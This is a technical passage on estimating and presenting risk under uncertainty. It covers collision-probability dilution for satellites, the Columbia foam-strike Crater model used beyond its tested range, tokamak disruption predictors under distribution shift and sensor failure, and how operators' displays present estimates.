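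Pc = (r²/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²).

The exponential measures how well the estimated distance fits a direct hit. The factor r²/2σ² reflects how small the collision circle is compared with the area in which the object might be. With a combined radius of 20 metres and an estimated miss of 200 metres, the results are:

| Position error σ | r²/2σ² | exp(−d²/2σ²) | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.08 | 0.00034 | 2.7 in 100,000 |
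| 141 m | 0.01 | 0.37 | 3.7 in 1,000 |
| 1 km | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| 5 km | 0.000008 | 0.9992 | 8.0 in 1,000,000 |

The probability peaks where σ equals d/√2, or 141 metres. It falls below that value because better tracking shows that the objects will probably miss, and above it because worse tracking spreads the possible positions over a larger area. At NASA's threshold, the operator would stay on course if the tracking error were 50 metres or 5 kilometres, and manoeuvre at the two values in between.

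Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, illustrate this with two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, they aren't next to each other. If they could be anywhere in it, they probably aren't next to each other either, but only because the car park is large.

With an error above about 1.4 kilometres, the probability in this example stays below 1 in 10,000 even if the estimated miss distance is zero. NASA's handbook covers that case with a separate rule, which recommends a manoeuvre whenever the estimated miss is smaller than the combined radius. But the rule rarely applies, since Hejduk and Snow found in their slides that only about 0.005% of recorded encounters had an estimated miss below 20 metres. They regard its benefit as mainly political, because it spares an operator from explaining why they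 ignored a predicted collision. The rule would also prevent few real collisions, because with an error of 5 kilometres, two satellites on course for a direct hit would have an estimated miss below 20 metres only 8 times in a million.

Real position errors usually differ between directions, often by a lot, so operators use a more general version of the formula. *Implementation Recommendations and Usage Boundaries for the Two-Dimensional Probability of Collision Calculation* checked that version against simulations of about 44,000 encounters. The formula was accurate for most of them but occasionally gave a probability far too low because the encounter broke one of its assumptions. Dilution is a separate problem that can occur even when every assumption holds.

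### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that dilution comes from treating lack of knowledge as if it were chance. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and an operator fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. A stronger push makes the collision less likely because it tends to move the satellite farther off its original path. Poor tracking widens the computed distribution in the same way but does not change the satellite's path.

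They say a method has *false confidence* in a claim if it almost always gives the claim a high probability, whether or not the claim is true. With a position error of 5 kilometres in the example above, the analyst always computes a probability of at least 99.999% that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are about to collide.

The theorem applies to any method that uses noisy data to produce a probability distribution for a fixed but unknown quantity, provided the distribution has no infinitely high peaks. Choose any probability short of 100%, such as 99.9%, and any frequency short of always. The theorem states that there is some false claim to which the method will give at least that probability at least that often. The argument has four steps:

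1. Draw a very small region around the true value.
2. The distribution's height is limited, so a small enough region almost always gets a tiny probability.
3. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the claim that the true value lies outside the region gets nearly all of the probability.
4. That claim is false, because the region was drawn around the true value.

This proves that such claims exist, but not that anyone would care about them, since no analyst would ask about a region drawn around a value they don't know. Balch and colleagues accept this limitation and show by a separate calculation that false confidence affects the claim that two satellites will miss each other, which operators do care about.

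Their calculation starts from an impending collision and works out how often the operator would detect it. In the simplified example, if the satellites are on course for a direct hit, tracking errors make exp(−d²/2σ²) equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With a threshold T, the chance that the computed probability exceeds it is therefore

1 − 2Tσ²/r²,

or zero if this is negative. At NASA's threshold, the operator would detect 99.9% of direct hits with an error of 50 metres, 50% with an error of 1 kilometre, and none above 1.4 kilometres.

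Detection rates for real satellites are also well below 100%. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman applied a general form of this formula to tracking records from 2021 to 2024, assuming a decision one day before closest approach. At the 1 in 10,000 threshold, the average chance of detecting an impending collision was 71% for Terra, 70% for NOAA-20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These figures cover only objects that trackers can follow, and they are valid only if the stated tracking errors are correct.

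A probability can be calibrated and still have a detection rate of zero. Suppose operators face a million encounters, each with a computed probability of 8 in a million, and eight end in collisions. The probabilities match the collision rate exactly, yet the operators detect none of the eight in advance. Preventing all eight would take a million manoeuvres. The theorem rules out using a low probability as evidence that tracking has shown a particular encounter to be safe, but the computed probability may still be calibrated.

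### Manoeuvring when the ellipsoids overlap

Balch and colleagues propose that operators stop using the collision probability and instead draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position in a chosen fraction of cases. If the ellipsoids overlap, or come within the satellites' combined radius of each other, the operator manoeuvres or gathers more tracking data to shrink the ellipsoids. If the ellipsoids are farther apart than that and both contain the true positions, the satellites can't collide.

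An ellipsoid extending four standard deviations from the estimate contains the true position 99.9% of the time. With ellipsoids of this size, the rule misses at most 0.227% of impending collisions, however poor the tracking. Balch and colleagues assume that tracking errors are unbiased and bell-shaped, and they note that this assumption can fail if there are too few observations or the prediction extends too far ahead.

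The disadvantage is that poor tracking makes the ellipsoids large. Suppose an operator uses a simpler version of the rule, with a single 95% ellipse for the relative position. If the error is 5 kilometres in every direction, the operator would have to act on any estimated miss below about 12 kilometres.

Hejduk and colleagues counted how many extra manoeuvres this would take. They tested the single-ellipse version of the rule and a less demanding alternative, the *maximum probability* rule, on about 11,000 encounters of 12 NASA satellites from 2017 and 2018. Under the maximum probability rule, the analyst keeps the estimated miss distance and the shape of the error fixed, shrinks the error until the probability peaks, and compares the peak with the usual threshold. The counts below cover only encounters in which the usual probability was diluted.

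| Time before closest approach | Manoeuvres under the usual rule | Maximum probability rule | 95% ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Only 40–45% of the encounters that called for a manoeuvre under the usual rule were diluted, so the maximum probability rule increased manoeuvres across all encounters by a factor of about 1.6. The same calculation gives a factor of roughly three to five for the overlap rule, not counting any extra manoeuvres outside the dilution region. Switching to 90% or 99% ellipses made little difference.

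Hejduk and colleagues thought the maximum probability rule might be workable for satellites with the number of objects tracked at the time, but not after a new radar had increased that number by the expected factor of three to ten. They considered the overlap rule too demanding in either case.

The maximum probability rule also gives less protection than its name suggests. In the example, the peak is above 1 in 10,000 whenever the estimated miss is below about 1.2 kilometres. But with an error of 5 kilometres, satellites on course for a direct hit would have an estimated miss that small only about 3% of the time. The rule assumes that the estimated distance would stay the same with better tracking, but Hejduk and colleagues point out that better tracking usually changes it.

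### Inference on the miss distance

Statisticians have proposed another rule that avoids dilution. The analyst assumes that the satellites will collide and calculates a *p-value*, which is how often tracking errors would produce an estimated miss distance at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value is very small, the data are hard to reconcile with a collision and the satellite can stay on course; otherwise, the operator manoeuvres it.

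In the simplified example, the p-value for a direct hit is exp(−d²/2σ²). The collision probability is this p-value multiplied by r²/2σ², the factor that causes dilution. As tracking gets worse, the p-value rises towards 1 because the data are less able to rule out a collision. An operator who manoeuvres whenever the p-value is at least 1 in 10,000 will fail to manoeuvre before only 1 in 10,000 direct hits, whatever the tracking error.

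Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* that the usual collision probability is never higher than their version of the p-value. They also compare the two on NASA records of 76,225 encounters, using the data nearest to 12 hours before closest approach.

The usual rule flagged 315 of the encounters in the comparison. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the p-value rule flagged 11,576, including all 315. With a cut-off of 10%, it flagged 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315. When Elkantassi and colleagues cut the position errors to a tenth without changing the estimated distances, the rule with the stricter cut-off flagged 1,791. Most of its extra warnings therefore came from imprecise tracking.

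These records contain no collisions, so the comparison shows how often the rules disagree but not which is right. The increase in workload is also uncertain. The stricter p-value rule flagged about 37 times as many encounters as the usual rule, while Morris and colleagues cite a preliminary NASA estimate that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Differences in the satellites, decision times and form of the test may explain some of that gap.

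Elkantassi and colleagues also cite a test on constructed cases, half of them collisions, in which the p-value separated collisions from misses better than the usual collision probability did. The test doesn't show how many unnecessary manoeuvres operators would make if they relied on the p-value where collisions are extremely rare.

Using a p-value can also lead an operator to prioritise the wrong encounter. In the table of examples, the encounter with a 50-metre error has a p-value of 0.00034, and the one with a 5-kilometre error has a p-value of 0.9992. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the operator would manoeuvre only in the poorly tracked case. Yet if the collision probabilities are calibrated, the well-tracked encounter is more than three times as likely to end in a collision. The p-value rule detects a fixed share of collisions for every satellite, but ranking encounters by calibrated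 probability prevents the most collisions for a given number of manoeuvres.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a third answer, to wait for more data. It uses the ratio of how probable the observations would be if a collision were coming to how probable they would be if it were not. Let a be the acceptable rate of false alarms and b the acceptable rate of missed collisions. The operator

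- manoeuvres if the ratio is at least (1 − b)/a;
- dismisses the warning if it is at most b/(1 − a);
- waits for more tracking if it is in between.

With a at 1% and b at 0.1%, the limits are about 100 and 0.001. Suppose 1 in 100,000 encounters of this kind ends in a collision. The ratio is the current odds of a collision divided by these starting odds. At the example's peak probability, where the error is 141 metres, the ratio is about 370, which is above the upper limit, so the operator manoeuvres. With an error of 5 kilometres, the ratio is 0.8, which is between the limits. The data have barely changed the odds, so the operator waits. The test therefore distinguishes a probability diluted by poor data from good evidence of safety.

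However, the test needs a credible starting rate, and the deadline for committing to a manoeuvre may arrive while the result is still "wait". The operator then needs a default, and the two sides disagree about what it should be. NASA lists a 2014 version of the test among the alternatives that are generally more conservative than its own method, and says operators may use them if they want more caution.

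### Adding up collision probabilities

Operators and regulators also want to know the chance of a collision over a satellite's lifetime. A common method treats encounters as independent and combines their probabilities:

P(at least one collision) = 1 − (1 − Pc₁)(1 − Pc₂)…(1 − Pcₙ).

When the probabilities are small, this is close to their sum. For the Hubble Space Telescope, which can't manoeuvre, the total from 2021 to 2024 was about 1.2%. In 2025, Morris and colleagues argued that it may be wrong to interpret this total in the natural way, as meaning that about 12 out of 1,000 telescopes like Hubble would suffer a collision in the same conditions.

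Tracking errors describe how estimates scatter around a true position, but a collision probability requires the distribution of true positions given an estimate. Converting one into the other with Bayes' theorem requires a starting assumption about how often each true position occurs. The standard formula for collision probability implicitly assumes that all positions in the encounter plane are equally likely. This may be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the computed probability will match the long-run frequency of collisions only if real encounters are spread roughly evenly across the plane.

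Encounters cannot be spread evenly over an infinite plane, but spreading them evenly over a large enough finite area gives almost the same result. The result depends mainly on how encounters are distributed within the range of the tracking error. An even spread within that range seems plausible for debris on unrelated orbits, but less so for satellites whose operators deliberately keep them apart.

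Morris and colleagues compared the combined collision probabilities for two satellites with estimates from a flux model, which treats debris like the molecules of a gas. The two methods roughly agreed for NOAA-20. For ICESat-2, the combined probability was much higher than the model's estimate, although Morris and colleagues had expected the hidden assumption to make it too low. At least one of the methods must be inaccurate for that orbit, but we can't tell which from the comparison. The modelled satellite also flew 40 kilometres higher than ICESat-2, and too large a combined radius could have inflated the combined probability, which grows with the square of that radius.

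Combined probabilities can also overstate how much manoeuvres help. For Terra, they implied that manoeuvring above the usual threshold would remove 91% of the collision risk, whereas operators would catch 71% of collisions according to the detection calculation. The figures were much closer for NOAA-20 (67% and 70%) and Fermi (46% and 39%). Morris and colleagues trust the detection rate more because it depends only on the tracking errors. They suggest estimating the remaining risk by multiplying the share of collisions that operators would miss by a separate estimate of the collision rate without manoeuvres. If that rate were 1% over a mission and operators detected 70% of collisions, the remaining risk would be about 0.3%, provided every manoeuvre worked.

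### What is mathematical and what concerns cost

Both sides accept the mathematics of dilution. Hejduk and colleagues, who defend NASA's practice, agree that a diluted low probability doesn't show that a satellite is safe. The empirical question of whether computed probabilities match collision frequencies remains unsettled, because collisions are rare and no one can observe what would have happened without a successful manoeuvre. The rest of the dispute is about what an operator should do when the data are inconclusive, which depends on the consequences of each choice.

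Hejduk and colleagues want "clear and convincing" evidence of danger before a satellite manoeuvres, whereas the lightning rules at Cape Canaveral require the launch team to have clear and convincing evidence that the weather is safe. They point out that a manoeuvre can fail, leave a thruster stuck or interrupt scientific observations. They also argue operators already accept far more risk from debris they can't see. By their figures, about 500,000 pieces are at least 1 centimetre across, large enough to end most missions, but the catalogue contained only about 22,000 objects. In their view, an inconclusive warning adds little to that background risk.

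In the 2019 version of their paper, Balch and colleagues reply that this encourages an unwise tolerance of "blind risk". They concede that current tracking may not be good enough to keep both collisions and manoeuvres rare, but they reject a measure that can't distinguish an unclear case from a safe one. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Hejduk and colleagues are defending their own programme's practice and Balch's company owns a collision-risk algorithm based partly on this research.

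The number of manoeuvres needed to prevent one collision is a better reason to accept a small risk than invisible debris is on its own, because a risk that operators can't avoid doesn't justify accepting one that they can. If the probabilities are calibrated, preventing one collision takes 10,000 manoeuvres at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 125,000 at 8 in a million. An operator who chose the first threshold on this basis has no reason to manoeuvre in the second case, but has a reason to request more tracking, which could reveal that the encounter is one of the few that will end in a collision.

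The balance also differs between operators. A science satellite may lose observations each time it manoeuvres, while a large constellation that manoeuvres automatically may lose very little. Morris and colleagues suggest that operators of such constellations might find a known detection rate worth the extra manoeuvres.

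## Predictions outside the conditions a model was built for

Poor tracking data show up in a collision calculation as a larger position error, but when a model is used in conditions it hasn't been tested in, its output may give no sign that anything is wrong. Engineers faced this problem in January 2003, when they had to judge whether a piece of foam had seriously damaged the space shuttle Columbia.

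### The Crater model

A piece of foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Mission managers had to decide whether the shuttle could return as planned. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on a shuttle's underside. On 1 February, Columbia broke up during re-entry, and all seven crew members died.

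According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the tests behind Crater used projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, fired at single tiles. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed they could hit a shuttle. The Board estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large as the largest test piece. The engineers thought at the time that it was 640 times as large.

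| Input to Crater | Validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1–3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

Three of these four inputs were within range. With the other inputs fixed, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to the diameter, so the prediction for a 6-inch piece is three times as deep as for a 2-inch piece. Nobody had measured whether real damage grows this way.

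Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in the tests with small pieces, so they regarded it as conservative. The equation also ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had not got through the tiles. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reprints part of the Board's report, says that they assumed this "without theoretical or experimental validation".

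Suppose Crater had predicted 1.5 times the true depth in every small test. Dividing its prediction for the large piece by 1.5 assumes that the error stays the same at 400 times the volume. But a large piece can hit several tiles at once, and the tests covered only single tiles, so Crater's error could have been larger, smaller or in the opposite direction. The engineers knew that Crater overestimated the depth for small debris, and they used judgement to discount its prediction for a large piece, where nobody had measured the error. The discounted prediction was therefore no evidence that the tiles had stopped the foam, although the original prediction didn't prove that the foam had got through.

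The fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. For those panels, the engineers used a similar equation, fitted to tests with ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of their reconstructions had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Investigators later made a hole in a panel that had flown 27 times on the shuttle Atlantis by firing a block of foam at it, Warwick reported for Flightglobal. The accident doesn't show whether the engineers were wrong about the tiles, but the same kind of reasoning failed on the leading edge.

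The engineers knew they were using Crater outside its range, and they noted this in the last lines of a briefing slide whose title was about the tool's "conservatism". The Board found NASA's tools for judging debris damage, including Crater, inadequate.

### Why a learned model stays confident

Crater returns a depth for any diameter entered, and a trained model likewise returns a probability for any input. Suppose a disruption model was trained on plasmas with temperatures of up to 10 units, and the hotter ones disrupted less often. It computes the score s = 2 − 0.5T from the temperature T and converts the score into a probability with the formula given earlier. At a temperature of 10, the model gives a 5% probability of disruption. At 30, it gives about 2 in a million, although its training data included no plasma hotter than 10.

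Many neural networks behave similarly, because their scores keep rising or falling along a nearly straight line far from the training data. The predictions of decision trees level off instead. A tree would give a plasma at 30 units the same 5% as the hottest plasmas in the training data. That estimate is less extreme but no better supported by evidence. The members of an ensemble can also all give the same wrong answer, as in the squall-line example.

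Recalibration doesn't solve this. Dividing the score by a temperature of 2 (the scaling factor, not the plasma's temperature) raises the estimate at 30 units from 2 in a million to 0.15%. Developers chose that factor using familiar cases, so they have no reason to trust either estimate.

Conformal intervals fail more visibly, but only if someone counts how often the true value falls outside them. Their coverage guarantee no longer applies after a distribution shift (a difference between the conditions in use and those in which developers built and tested the model). In the earlier example, 99 held-out days gave an interval of plus or minus 5 knots with 90% coverage. Suppose the errors follow a bell-shaped curve and a new season doubles their spread. The interval is still plus or minus 5 knots and still labelled 90%, but it now contains the true wind only 59% of the time. If the spread stays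 the same but the predictions become 5 knots too low on average, coverage falls to 50%, and in nearly every miss the wind is stronger than the interval's upper limit.

### Disruption predictors on a new machine

Operators of the ITER tokamak will face this problem on its first runs. ITER is larger than any tokamak whose records could train a predictor, and at full power it can tolerate few disruptions that would provide training data. *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) says that differences in size and operating conditions make existing predictors less reliable on such machines. Researchers test how a predictor transfers between machines by treating J-TEXT, a small Chinese tokamak, as the old machine and EAST, a larger one, as the new. *Cross-Tokamak Deployment Study of Plasma Disruption Predictors Based on Convolutional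 Autoencoder* (2023), which takes this approach, says that a predictor needs data from the new machine to adapt to it.

Some of what a model learns on one tokamak applies to others. *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (2020) found that adding disruptive runs from other tokamaks improved predictions on a new one, whereas adding uneventful runs made them worse. Plasmas close to a disruption behave similarly on different machines, but normal operation differs from one machine to the next. A transferred predictor may therefore recognise many disruptions and still raise false alarms, because it hasn't learned the new machine's normal behaviour.

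With suitable data, adaptation can work well. In *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor* (2022), a model adapted to EAST performed about as well as one trained on 1,896 EAST runs. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) notes that, on a new tokamak's first run, a transferred model could still struggle to tell normal plasma from plasma nearing a disruption. It reports that its own J-TEXT model separated the two on EAST, and that a suitable alarm threshold could therefore work from the start. But operators would have to choose that threshold before they had any runs to check it against.

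Conditions also drift on a single machine. EXL-50U, a tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN, produced its first plasma in January 2024 and reached a current of 1 million amps in April 2025. In *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a predictor from 802 of its runs. To test the design, they shuffled those runs and held back a fifth of them each time. They then tested the finished system on 160 later runs.

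| Result | Shuffled runs | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disruptions detected | 84.1% | 82.4% (42 of 51) |
| Share of other runs with a false alarm | 7.2% | 16.5% (18 of 109) |

Detection hardly changed, but the false alarm rate more than doubled. If the true rate were still 7.2%, 18 or more false alarms in 109 runs would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used separately trained models and may have used different alarm thresholds. Still, Zhou and colleagues explain why shuffling makes a model look better than it is. Shuffling mixes runs from different periods, so the training and test runs resemble each other more than past runs resemble future ones. A team that wants to know how a model will do next month should train it on earlier runs and test it on later ones.

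Disruptions also became less common, falling from 67% of the 802 runs to 32% of the later ones. At the shuffled test's detection and false-alarm rates, about 96% of alarms would have been right with the earlier share of disruptions and about 85% with the later share. With the extra false alarms, the actual figure was 70% (42 of 60).

A change in how often runs disrupt can ruin a model's calibration without affecting its discrimination. Suppose a model's estimates of the probability of disruption were calibrated when 67% of runs disrupted. If that share falls to 32% and nothing else changes, an estimate of 80% should now be 48%.

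### When sensors fail

A sensor failure can also turn a familiar plasma into an unfamiliar input. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, tested this with TokaMark, a set of data and prediction tasks from the British tokamak MAST. He trained four models on 200 runs with mostly complete data. Each model used 150 milliseconds of 18 signals to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds later. Gupta then replaced parts of the data from 50 test runs with zeros. He also counted how often a sharp drop in the predicted current would have raised an alarm before the disruption.

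| Model | Rise in error, half of all values lost at random | Largest rise in error, end of the record lost | Disruptions detected, full data | Disruptions detected, last quarter lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees on summary statistics) | 145% | 37% | 40% | Not reported |
| LSTM (a network that reads the record in order) | 57% | 212% | 52% | 0% |
| Transformer | 85% | 205% | 48% | 8% |
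| Convolutional network | 201% | 168% | 60% | 46% |

Losing the end of the record matters most for safety, because the heat and electrical disturbance before a disruption can disable sensors just when the predictor needs them. In the worst cases, all three neural networks did worse than always predicting the average current would have. The trees were less affected, partly because they use summaries of the whole record, although Gupta only approximated the data loss for them and probably understated it. The best model also depended on the fault, with the LSTM performing best on scattered gaps and worst on a missing end.

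Losing the plasma current signal raised the error by 28% to 140%, depending on the model. This is unsurprising, since the models were predicting plasma current. None of them gave a confidence estimate, so the tests don't show whether confidence would have fallen along with accuracy.

Filling the gaps with values other than zero sometimes helped. When half the values were missing at random, repeating the last valid reading removed almost all of the LSTM's extra error. When the last quarter of the record was missing, filling it with each signal's average raised the LSTM's detection rate from 0% to 100%.

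Gupta takes this as a recovery because the zeros had hidden the drop in current. But the same model detected only 52% of disruptions with complete data, and deleting data can't add information. More likely, the filled-in values themselves set off the alarm, in which case it would also sound in healthy runs. The tests can't confirm this because all 50 runs ended in a disruption, so there was no false alarm rate to measure. Gupta also trained each model only once and chose the alarm thresholds using the test runs.

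### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is a written operating range that lists the conditions in which developers have compared the model with outcomes. NASA later called for such limits in its modelling standard. For Crater, checking that the diameter was no more than 2 inches would have been enough. The engineers already knew about the limit, so the software should withhold predictions outside the range rather than just attach a note.

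Separate ranges for each input miss unfamiliar combinations. Suppose plasma current and density usually rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. A run has a current two standard deviations above average and a density two below. Neither is unusual alone, but the pair is. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance D, takes the correlation into account. For two inputs that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages,

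D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

This gives a distance of 8.9 for the odd pair, compared with 2.1 if both inputs were two standard deviations above average.

For inputs with many signals, developers can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. It reconstructs unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error is a sign that the input is unfamiliar. But the plasma also looks unfamiliar shortly before a disruption, which is why some disruption predictors use the reconstruction error as their alarm. A detector that withdraws the estimate whenever the input looks unfamiliar may therefore withdraw it when a disruption is becoming more likely.

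Developers can set a detector to flag 1% of familiar cases, for example, but they can't tell from this what share of unfamiliar cases it will miss. The detector also checks only the inputs. If a new wall material makes disruptions more likely at the same readings, the detector has no unusual inputs to flag. Such a change can be detected only from outcomes, so teams also need the in-service monitoring described earlier.

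Sensor cross-checks compare a reading with what other instruments imply. Plasma current, for example, can be calculated from the magnetic field around the plasma. Gupta reports that when the main current sensor failed in the last year of the Alcator C-Mod tokamak, staff used this calculation instead, and the disruption predictor detected as many disruptions as before. But a cross-check works only if the instruments fail independently. On MAST, two instruments that measure the plasma's density and light emission shared a trigger, so when it fired late, both lost the same stretch of data. Developers can also train a model to distinguish a missing signal from a reading of zero.

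*Adaptive recalibration* adjusts the estimates as outcomes arrive. For a 90% interval, the software might add 0.9 knots to the half-width after each miss and subtract 0.1 knots after each hit. These changes balance when 10% of the outcomes are misses, so coverage eventually returns to about 90% even if the weather has changed. In the example where the errors doubled, the half-width has to grow from 5 knots to 10. With one forecast a day, it would take about a month to reach 9, and the intervals would be too narrow during that month. Larger steps would adapt faster but make the width vary more from day to day. The method also needs outcomes, so it can't correct estimates for accidents that almost never happen or for runs that the protection system stops.

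### When the screen shows "no valid estimate"

If one of these checks fails, the display should show "no valid estimate" and the reason instead of the number. A default of 50% would be wrong, because 50% is itself an estimate and could fall on either side of the threshold. Leaving the last valid number on the screen would hide the failure.

The message means that the model provides no evidence either way. The operator should then:

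1. Stop using the model's number, including any earlier value, and not try to correct it by judgement.
2. Find out whether a sensor has failed or the conditions are new. A tested backup signal may restore the estimate after a sensor fault, but not in new conditions.
3. Apply the hard limits and any other evidence that doesn't depend on the model.
4. Hold the operation if a new measurement could settle the question before the deadline.
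5. If the deadline arrives without independent evidence that going ahead is safe, follow the default that the team wrote down beforehand.

For a rocket on the pad, the default should be no-go, because standing down is safe and the lightning rules already treat uncertainty as a no-go. The choice is harder for a satellite, because a manoeuvre carries risks of its own. During a plasma run there is no time for any of these steps, so designers have to build in a response, such as switching to a simpler alarm based on a sensor that still works.

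Columbia could not stay in orbit indefinitely, so waiting was useful only for learning more and preparing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing from military cameras or telescopes. On 22 January, managers dropped the effort to get them because nobody could show a "mandatory" need, although the engineers needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the engineers had to prove the shuttle unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it safe.

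At the Board's request, NASA later studied what it could have done. The crew could easily have inspected the wing on a spacewalk, and they could have stayed in orbit until 15 February by rationing supplies. Round-the-clock work could have made Atlantis ready to launch a rescue by 10 February. The Board considered a rescue challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within the first week.

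A strict no-go default would stop a new tokamak from ever running, because nobody has tested its disruption predictor under any conditions yet. Its operators can start with low-power runs, in which a disruption does little harm, and raise the power in small steps, comparing the predictor's estimates with the outcomes before each increase. Until they have made that comparison at a given power level, they have to plan each run at that level as if the predictor might miss a disruption.

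## Showing the estimate to the operator

Once an estimate has passed its validity checks, the operator still has to understand and use it. Designers can show it as a number, a word, an interval, a trend or a list of possible outcomes. They also choose whether the screen recommends an action, what is always visible, and whether the model's past record appears beside the estimate. Much of the evidence comes from simulator studies of pilots making decisions during a flight, so applying it to go or no-go decisions takes some judgement.

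### An estimate for each case

Ice can make an aircraft stall, sometimes with little warning. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed 386 regional airline pilots and found that 93% detected ice mainly by looking for it, although pilots can't always see every surface, especially at night. The team was developing a "smart icing system", in which a neural network uses the aircraft's behaviour to estimate how badly ice is affecting it.

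McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots use a decision aid better when they know its current confidence level. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a confidence estimate that changed during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. These pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. This matters in a countdown because the team can withdraw an earlier "go" decision.

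Both groups had some information about reliability, so the experiment supports showing an estimate for each case instead of a single figure for the model.

Parmar's (2020) master's thesis, *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, measured how much adding a probability to a weather image affects decisions. In the study, 324 students looked at radar images of past storms and judged whether flight routes were safe. Three of the four groups also saw the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather at least once in the next 45 minutes. Parmar simulated these probabilities at three levels of accuracy, the lowest matching current forecasting and the highest probably unattainable. After each decision, the students said how confident they were that it was right.

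The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better. Someone who always states 50% scores 0.25.

| What the students saw | Score of the probabilities | Score of the students |
|---|---|---|
| Radar only | None shown | 0.24 |
| Radar and probabilities of current accuracy | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Radar and more accurate probabilities | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Radar and highly accurate probabilities | 0.04 | 0.14 |

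With radar alone, the students did little better than chance. The probabilities helped, but even the best group improved only about half as much as it could have, since a student who adopted the most accurate probabilities would have scored about 0.04. Parmar hadn't told the students how accurate the probabilities were, so they had to learn this from feedback, which may explain part of the gap.

The students also did better when they compared two routes than when they judged one. A launch team choosing between today and tomorrow might likewise benefit from seeing both probabilities side by side. But in the journal version of the research, *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, Parmar and Thomas (2020) call the task "simplified" and "aviation-like". Only 21 pilots took part in the thesis experiment, two of them in the radar-only group, so the results are mainly evidence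 about students.

### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A *status display* describes the situation and leaves the response to the operator, while a *command display* recommends an action. In an aircraft, for example, a status display might show that ice is building up on the tail, and a command display might show an instruction to pull back on the controls.

In an earlier icing experiment led by Sarter, nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 simulated approaches. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

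Wrong advice is especially dangerous here because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. Pilots lower the nose to recover from a stalled wing but pull back to recover from a stalled tail. A status display can also give a wrong diagnosis, but the pilot still has to work out the response and may notice then that the diagnosis doesn't fit. This is a plausible reason for the difference between the displays, though the experiment had only nine pilots in each group.

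Sarter's team concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable, and extended this advice to space flight, medicine and process control. That follows if both displays help equally when they are right. If a command display helps more, for example by saving time, it could be the better choice even with an imperfect aid. Suppose that over 100 approaches a correct command prevents 10 stalls and a wrong one causes 30, while a correct description prevents 8 and a wrong one causes 15. If a is the share of cases in which the aid is right, the two displays do equally well when

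10a − 30(1 − a) = 8a − 15(1 − a),

which gives a = 15/17, or 88%. Above that accuracy, the command display prevents more stalls.

A command is most useful when the operator has only seconds to act. Before a go or no-go call, the operator usually has time to decide from a description of the situation, so a command saves little time and the case for a status display is stronger. A recommendation also combines an estimate with a threshold, and the operator may need to question each separately. If the screen shows only "GO", a launch director who disagrees can't tell whether the model's weather forecast is more favourable than hers or whether someone has set the threshold too high.

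### Numbers and words

Verbal estimates are quick to read but ambiguous. If the threshold for a no-go is a 25% chance of a violation, the right decision could be a go if the forecaster uses "unlikely" to mean 10%, but a no-go if she means 30%. Parmar raises the same objection to a cockpit weather radar that labels some storms "possibly hazardous", because pilots may read too much or too little risk into the phrase.

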